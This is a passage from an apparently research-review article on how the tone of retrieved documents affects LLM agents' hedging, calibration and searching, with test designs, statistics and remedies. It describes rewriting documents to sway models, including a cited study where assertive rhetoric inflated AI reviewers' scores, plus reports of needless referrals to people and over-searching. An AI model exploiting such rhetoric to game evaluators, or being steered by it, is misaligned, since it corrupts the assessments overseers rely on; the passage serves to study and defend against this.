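None of these studies tested this inference. The questions in *SELFDOUBT* came with no retrieved text, and the paper lists robustness to changes in style as untested. Wang's tasks were self-contained puzzles, and *Wrong with Confidence* left out questions that depend on a passage. Gani and colleagues included some tasks that require reading a legal text or a short story, but they did not vary the tone of that text.

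### What numbers add

A model can state its confidence as a percentage, which is less vague than "perhaps". *SELFDOUBT* asked for a percentage with every answer. On average, the percentage had an AUROC of 0.745, almost the same as the hedge-to-verify ratio, and the two together reached 0.790. The percentage and the wording therefore contain partly different information.

The confidence percentages that models state still need correcting. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate, so it was useful for ranking cases but not as a probability. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), a model's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.357 at first and 0.340 when the model evaluated its own answers, but training it to state its confidence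 reduced the error to 0.036.

Retrieval can also affect how well a model's numerical confidence matches its accuracy. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025) tested four OpenAI and Anthropic models on 783 factual questions with and without web search. Search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7%, but it also raised its calibration error from 0.10 to 0.17. Calibration error rose in the other three models too.

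Kale attributes this to overconfidence, but that can't be the whole explanation. A model that is right 90.7% of the time can overstate its accuracy by at most 9.3 points on average, which is less than the reported error. GPT-5 must have given some correct answers with low confidence, unless the two figures cover different sets of answers.

A correction that works before an agent reads anything may also stop working later. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, fitted a correction to three models before they retrieved evidence for multi-step questions. It improved calibration after one or two rounds of retrieval, but after three rounds calibration was worse than with no correction in all three models. Chhikara also notes that confidence in an answer does not show how much another search would help. An agent with a well-calibrated confidence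 of 60% may still have a birth register to consult, or it may have nothing left to read.

Token-level uncertainty does not rely on what a model states about itself. One version is entropy,

−Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is low when one token has nearly all the probability. It can be low even when the text sounds doubtful, because a model can be almost certain that its next word will be "perhaps".

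Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, tracked entropy and two other measures of uncertainty through the reasoning of five small models. On school mathematics problems, the shape of the resulting curves predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of up to 0.807, or up to 0.801 using only the first 300 tokens. Uncertainty fell more steeply when the model was right. On a set of logic problems, the predictions for two of the models were close to chance.

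These measures don't require a list of hedges, but a retrieved document in the context can still influence them, and so can the model's own earlier reasoning, as in *The Cost of Reasoning*. An agent that has written "4 March 1961" five times will probably give that date a high probability, even if it took the date from the same unreliable biography each time.

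## How can an agent be tested for this, and what reduces it?

An agent's hedges and stated confidence can both come from a document it has read, so neither alone shows whether the document's tone affected the agent. A developer can test this by giving the agent the same questions with paired documents and comparing the results. No published experiment appears to include every step below, but most address a weakness in an experiment already described.

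### Writing the documents

Suppose a developer has 200 questions and a fixed list of search results for each. One document in each list contains the answer. A person or a model rewrites this document in several tones, always starting from the original. The table shows one sentence from each version of the biography of Elena Marsh.

| Version | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Plain original | Elena Marsh was born on 4 March 1961. |
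| Longer neutral | Elena Marsh, the British architect, was born on 4 March 1961. |
| Hesitant | It seems that Elena Marsh was born on 4 March 1961. |
| Certain | Without any doubt, Elena Marsh was born on 4 March 1961. |
| Bureaucratic | The date of birth of said individual is 4 March 1961. |

The last four sentences have eleven words each. The longer neutral one repeats a fact from elsewhere in the biography, so it adds length but no information.

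The developer should compare the last three versions with the longer neutral one, because rewriting changes a text whatever tone the writer intends. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that three models made the style of personal stories more regular. The changes were nearly the same whether the models were told to improve a story or only to rewrite it, and smaller when they were told to keep the author's voice.

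To separate the effect of tone from the effect of rewriting, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two models rewrite 120 research papers to make their claims either more assertive or more cautious. Five models then scored the papers as peer reviewers. On average, the assertive rewrites raised a paper's overall score by 0.19 points on a scale that goes up to 10, and the cautious ones lowered it by 0.35.

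The size of the effect depended on which model did the rewriting. Under standard reviewing instructions, the gap between assertive and cautious versions was 0.55 points when Anthropic's Opus 4.8 wrote them and 0.39 when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. The exact phrasing matters too, since results in *AfriSyCo* differed between prompt formats. When Ni repeated an experiment with independently written notes, assertive wording still had a reliable effect, but the supposed writer's authority did not. A test therefore needs at least two sets of documents by different writers.

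Next, someone who doesn't know the purpose of the test lists the claims in each version, with claims about Marsh in one list and claims about the evidence in another. Both lists should be the same for every version. "It seems that" adds nothing to either list, but "surviving records are incomplete" and "historians agree" each add a claim about the evidence. Even "records on file indicate", in the bureaucratic biography at the start, mentions a source that the plain version doesn't mention.

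Software can't easily check whether a rewritten document keeps its original meaning. Li and colleagues automatically checked features such as citations, labels and equations, but relied on instructions to the rewriting models to preserve the meaning. *RARE* (2025), a robustness test for retrieval systems, translates documents into another language and back to get the same answer in a different style. Testers can't control how certain the result sounds with this method.

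The test also needs a hesitantly worded document that is irrelevant to the question, such as a page about a lighthouse's history. Hedging in Marsh's biography can be a good reason to doubt her birth date, but any change that hedging in the lighthouse page causes in the agent's belief about Marsh is an error.

The lighthouse page needs a plain version for comparison, because irrelevant text can lower a model's confidence whatever its tone. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models became steadily less certain of their next words as the number of distracting passages rose from zero to ten. Models also reasoned for longer when the distractors were more similar to the question, but their output was slightly shorter when the distractors were longer.

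### Running the test and measuring the results

The agent answers every question several times with each version of a document, and the rewritten version keeps the original's place in the search results. Each model should read both the hesitant and the certain documents on the same tasks, which would fill the gap in Zhou and Wang's main table.

The neutral runs must be new, especially if the developer chose questions that the agent had already answered correctly. In the peer-review experiment, papers that a model had first scored 8 to 10 tended to score lower after rewriting in either direction, and papers it had first scored 1 to 3 tended to score higher. Some of this is probably chance, since an extreme score is usually followed by a less extreme one. Similarly, an agent will get some questions wrong that it first got right, whatever the tone.

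A developer can measure copied wording by counting hedges in the agent's own claims. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* provides a word list and a useful rule that a marker doesn't count if one of the three words before it is a negation. "Not clearly", for example, doesn't count as a booster. The study left quotations in because they were rare in its texts, but an agent that reads documents will quote them often. The developer should remove quoted and reported hedges before counting, because they express the source's doubt.

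A model can help find hedges and rate how decisive a text sounds. Liu and Cohan had one extract hedges from answers and told it to leave out facts and any phrase that mentioned a date, a historical record or another source of information. A person should still check a sample. In *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a model's ratings of how decisive 800 texts sounded correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings, which is good enough for averages but not for judging single sentences.

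To measure an agent's conduct, the developer counts its searches, the tokens it reads, and the tokens it writes. Recording whether each extra search found anything new also helps.

To measure calibration as well as accuracy, the developer can copy the finished run and ask for a confidence percentage in the copy, so that the request can't affect the agent's search. The developer also needs to check how well the wording of answers matches their accuracy. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped a Qwen model's answers by the hedge it wrote, and found that 79.9% were right when it sounded confident, 41.7% when it wrote something like "likely", and 28.3% when it was "not sure". But about two thirds of the answers had no such wording, and 58.7% of those were right. If these differences in accuracy shrink when the agent reads hesitant documents, its wording has become a less useful guide to whether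 an answer is right.

### A worked comparison

Suppose an agent answers each of the 200 questions once with the longer neutral document and once with the hesitant one.

| | Right with the hesitant document | Wrong with the hesitant document |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the neutral document | 130 | 30 |
| Wrong with the neutral document | 12 | 28 |

The agent's accuracy fell from 80% to 71% with the hesitant document. It did worse on 30 questions and better on 12. The other 158 had the same outcome with both versions, so they can't be used to tell which version was better.

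The sign test uses only the 42 questions whose outcome changed. If tone made no difference, each of them would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 12, in either direction, is

2 × [C(42, 30) + C(42, 31) + … + C(42, 42)] / 2⁴² ≈ 0.008,

where C(42, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions from 42. A difference this large would therefore appear by chance about 8 times in 1,000. That is good evidence that the hesitant version made the agent less accurate, but it doesn't mean there is a 99.2% probability that tone has an effect. It also can't show whether tone was the cause if the documents differed in some other way.

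The 95% interval for the 9-point fall runs from about 3 to 15 points. If the developer had used different questions for each version and got the same two accuracies, the interval would have run from about 1 to 17. A small test would be weak evidence even with the same proportions. If the agent did worse on 5 questions and better on 2, the sign test would give a p-value of 0.45.

Several runs of the same question should be counted as one question. If the agent answers each question five times with each version of the document, the developer can count a question as worse when the agent gets fewer right answers with the hesitant version. The developer can compare token use the same way, but this method doesn't measure the size of the change, so the developer should also report the typical increase in tokens.

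The developer should choose the main comparison in advance. With three tones and four measures there are twelve comparisons, and the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 by luck is

1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%,

if they are independent. A common correction divides 0.05 by 12, which lowers the threshold to about 0.004. The result above would miss it unless the developer had already named it as the main one.

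### Telling the agent to ignore tone

If the test finds an effect, the easiest response is to add an instruction to the prompt. Li and colleagues gave their reviewing models a stricter prompt that required concrete evidence for high scores, with instructions not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. This lowered the average score by 1.36 points but did not make the models less sensitive to confident wording. The gap between assertive and cautious papers was 0.61 points, compared with 0.47 under the standard prompt.

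This is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested on text with an altered tone, along with neutral rewriting, paraphrasing and monitoring the agent's reasoning. The evidence for the remaining remedies comes from work on memory, calibration and search, so it is only plausible that they would help against tone.

### Recording each claim before reasoning

An agent could turn each document into a short record before it starts to reason. For Marsh, the record would contain the claim that she was born on 4 March 1961, the source (the biography) and the stated certainty (hedged). The agent could then reason in plain sentences, because the record would preserve the doubt and show that it came from the biography.

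The best evidence for this format is Kwon's *Explicit, Not Longer*, from August 2026. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two forms, with the source and certainty either in labelled fields or in brackets after the claim. A model compressed both forms under the same tight limits and alongside the same unrelated notes. Another model, which was not told which form each result came from, then judged whether it still expressed the original doubt.

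| Model | Doubt kept, labelled fields | Doubt kept, brackets | Claims where fields did better | Claims where brackets did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.3% | 14.4% | 37 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.1% | 40.8% | 30 | 8 |

Kwon then published a prediction, wrote 60 new claims and repeated the test on Haiku. The difference was 15.6 points, and labelled fields did better on 38 claims and worse on 1.

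The records were slightly longer than the bracketed notes, but length doesn't explain the result, because neither model kept the doubt any better when Kwon added a neutral sentence to the bracketed notes. Labels accounted for about 10 points of improvement in Haiku and 13 in Sonnet. Notes that stated the source and certainty in full sentences did about as well as labelled ones, so a developer who prefers prose may not need the labels. However, a program can check that a labelled field is present but can't reliably find every hedge in prose.

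The format worked badly when sources disagreed, because one field had to hold two attributions. An agent that finds two birth dates for Marsh should therefore keep a separate record for each source. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveys how signs of doubt change as they move through a system. It distinguishes between what a doubt is about and whose doubt it is, so a record would have separate entries for "the biography hedges the date" and "the agent is unsure of the date".

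Each record adds only a few tokens, and it is better to write it at the start. In a small pilot, Kwon asked a model to restore doubts that had been dropped from its notes. This used 23.4% more input tokens and changed none of the ten final results, because the next round of compression removed the doubts again.

A record also has to be specific. In another of Kwon's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly granted access 77% of the time without a general "unverified" label and 18% with it, but the label had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen 2.5 72B. When the note was correct, the label made Claude Haiku 4.5 refer 74% of requests to a person unnecessarily.

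None of this shows that records would keep a document's tone out of an agent's reasoning. If the original page stays in the context, its wording can still influence every later thought. Removing the page would prevent that, but the agent would lose any detail that the record left out.

### Grades that can't go up

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes a stricter system that would stop an agent from gradually treating weak evidence as strong. Each piece of evidence gets one of four grades: verified, supported, plausible or speculative. The software can lower a grade but never raise it, so a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. A claim counts as verified only if it follows from a recorded tool result by steps that Lean 4, a proof checker, accepts.

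The system answered all 120 numerical questions about tables correctly. The same model with the same tools but without the proof checks answered 114 correctly. However, those questions came with a correct formal translation. When the models had to translate the questions themselves, Claude Sonnet made errors in 3.3% of cases and Claude Opus in 1.7%.

Applied to Marsh, the rule would stop the word "undoubtedly" from turning a plausible date into a verified one. It wouldn't stop a hesitant document from lowering a grade without good reason. The rule is also too strict about combining evidence. Two independent sources can justify more confidence than either does alone, but under the rule two plausible claims could never add up to a supported one.

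This method takes a lot of work, since someone has to define and check what each kind of source can prove. That is practical for a table but much harder for a biography. A developer could use the grades without the formal proofs, but a model would then have to assign the grades, and a source's tone might influence which ones it assigns.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Other methods try to match a model's wording to how sure it is. Liu and colleagues compare how decisive each claim sounds with how often 20 more answers from the same model support it. In their method, MetaFaith, one model writes instructions for another to reflect on its confidence and express it in words. This improved the match by up to 61% across 14 models and 10 datasets, and people preferred the results 83% of the time over those from a simple request to express uncertainty. The method needs longer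 instructions but no training.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train the model instead. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, samples ten answers to each training question and adds a hedge to each answer according to how well the answers agree. On a scale where 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated, three models improved from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Asking the original models to express uncertainty gave 0.55 to 0.59. Training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 3.6 points in the model they examined most closely. Preparing the data took 15 hours, and training took about 2.5 hours per model on one specialised chip.

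These methods should help when an agent copies hedges without becoming less sure. But if the hesitant biography lowers the agent's confidence in Marsh's birth date from 0.95 to 0.70, its wording should change from "certain" to "likely" on the scale that Eikema and colleagues use. The agent would then report its lower confidence honestly, even though the biography's tone caused the drop.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to correct how confident a finished answer sounds. The software estimates that confidence and adjusts the estimate using earlier answers marked right or wrong. It then looks up hedges that suggest the adjusted level, and a model rewrites the answer with them. This improved calibration by up to 58% across five models and three sets of questions. The method needs marked answers and extra model calls.

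This correction comes after the agent has answered, so it can't prevent unnecessary searches. It could also fail if the documents change, because a correction fitted to plainly worded documents might leave answers overconfident when they are based on documents that sound too certain.

A developer could also control the agent with an explicit signal of uncertainty instead of hedges. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* describes a model that puts a special marker in its reasoning when it is uncertain. Software could respond to the marker and ignore words like "perhaps", which may have come from a document. But the model sometimes gives a wrong answer without the marker, and a hesitant document might cause it to use the marker too often.

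### Limits on searching

The main problem hesitant documents caused in Zhou and Wang's experiment was extra searches, which a fixed limit would contain whatever their cause. Luo (2026) measured how accurately a model answered 200 HotpotQA questions after different numbers of searches in *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?*.

| Searches allowed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 18.5% | 34.0% | 43.0% | 46.0% | 47.0% |

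This system would have scored one point lower with a limit of three than with a limit of four, and thirteen points lower with a limit of one. The right limit will differ for other agents and harder questions.

*Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) describes a method that makes the agent answer from the evidence it already has when it nears its budget limit. Before the agent writes its next passage, a separate controller chooses whether it will search, break up the question or answer. This might make hesitation in the agent's reasoning less likely to lead to another search. Forcing an answer is risky if the question has none, so the agent should also be allowed to say it doesn't know. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search made models more accurate on answerable questions but less likely to decline unanswerable ones. Most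 models also used the most resources on the unanswerable questions.

*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a stopping rule that adapts to the question by ending a search during training when several results in a row add little. An agent that keeps retrieving the same biography needs something close to this, but nobody appears to have tested the rule on documents written in a hesitant tone.

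Luo trained a small model to judge whether an agent had enough evidence and to list what was missing. In the 200-question sample, 27.3% of the agent's searches came after it already had enough evidence to answer correctly. On 800 other questions, the judge reduced searches by 3.70% and accuracy by 0.625 points. It stopped the agent early on 69 questions, and 27 of those stops were unsafe by Luo's definition. In an earlier trial, a simpler judge that gave only a yes or no cut the average number of searches from 2.6 to 1.4 but lowered accuracy by 5 points.

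A judge like this reads the same documents as the agent. If the biography states that records of Marsh's life are incomplete, the judge may list the missing records as a gap and let the search continue. Luo used ordinary documents, so the experiment can't show how often this would happen.

Over-certain documents can make an agent stop searching too soon, and search limits don't prevent this. The developer could require a check before the agent answers, such as confirming that the biography describes the right Elena Marsh. Models rarely do this unprompted. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 5.7% of attempted answers to questions with a missing subject stated the assumed subject or noted that something was missing. A required check would add at least one step to every easy question.

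The developer could also watch for unusual reasoning during a run. Zhou and Wang's monitor, which tracks their three measures of reasoning style, distinguished affected runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.94. When set to catch 95% of affected runs, it also flagged 6.2% of normal ones. Zhou and Wang designed both the disturbance and the monitor, so the monitor may do worse on documents that happen to be hesitant or on styles they did not test.

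### The difficulty with neutral rewriting

The most direct remedy is to rewrite every retrieved document in a neutral tone before the agent reads it. The rewriter then has to decide how to handle any uncertainty the source expresses.

If the rewriter treats doubt as part of the content, the doubt still reaches the agent. When Zhou and Wang had a model paraphrase their hesitant documents, it kept the statements that the evidence was incomplete. The paraphrase was faithful, since a reader may need to know that evidence is missing.

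If the rewriter removes expressions of doubt, hedged and unhedged dates look the same to the agent, even if the hedged ones are wrong more often. A rewriter can also remove sources. The instructions in *Mostly Reading* (2026), written to make encyclopedia articles more uniform, require the model to keep every fact, add no claims and stay within 20% of the original length. But they tell it to delete phrases such as "According to", which show who made a claim.

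Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Reading with Intent*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters to rewrite sarcastic passages in a neutral tone, then gave four Llama 2 and Qwen2 models ten passages per question. When the passages were accurate, rewriting raised the share of right answers by an average of 2.8 percentage points, roughly back to the level for ordinary passages. Most of the gain came from the Llama 2 models, and the largest Qwen2 model gained only 0.2 points.

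When some sarcastic passages contained false details, the average barely changed. In one of these tests, the larger Llama 2 model gained 4.5 points and the smaller one lost 3.1. Reichman and colleagues suggest that models sometimes use sarcasm as a sign that a passage is unreliable, and that rewriting removes this sign. Removing a hedge could do more harm, because a hedge is a more direct sign of unreliability.

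A rewriter could put the doubt in a labelled field and leave the rest of the text neutral. The agent would read Marsh's date of birth in a plain sentence, with a note that the wording in the biography was hedged. This would keep the information and give the agent fewer hesitant phrases to copy, but no one appears to have tested neutral text and a labelled field together.
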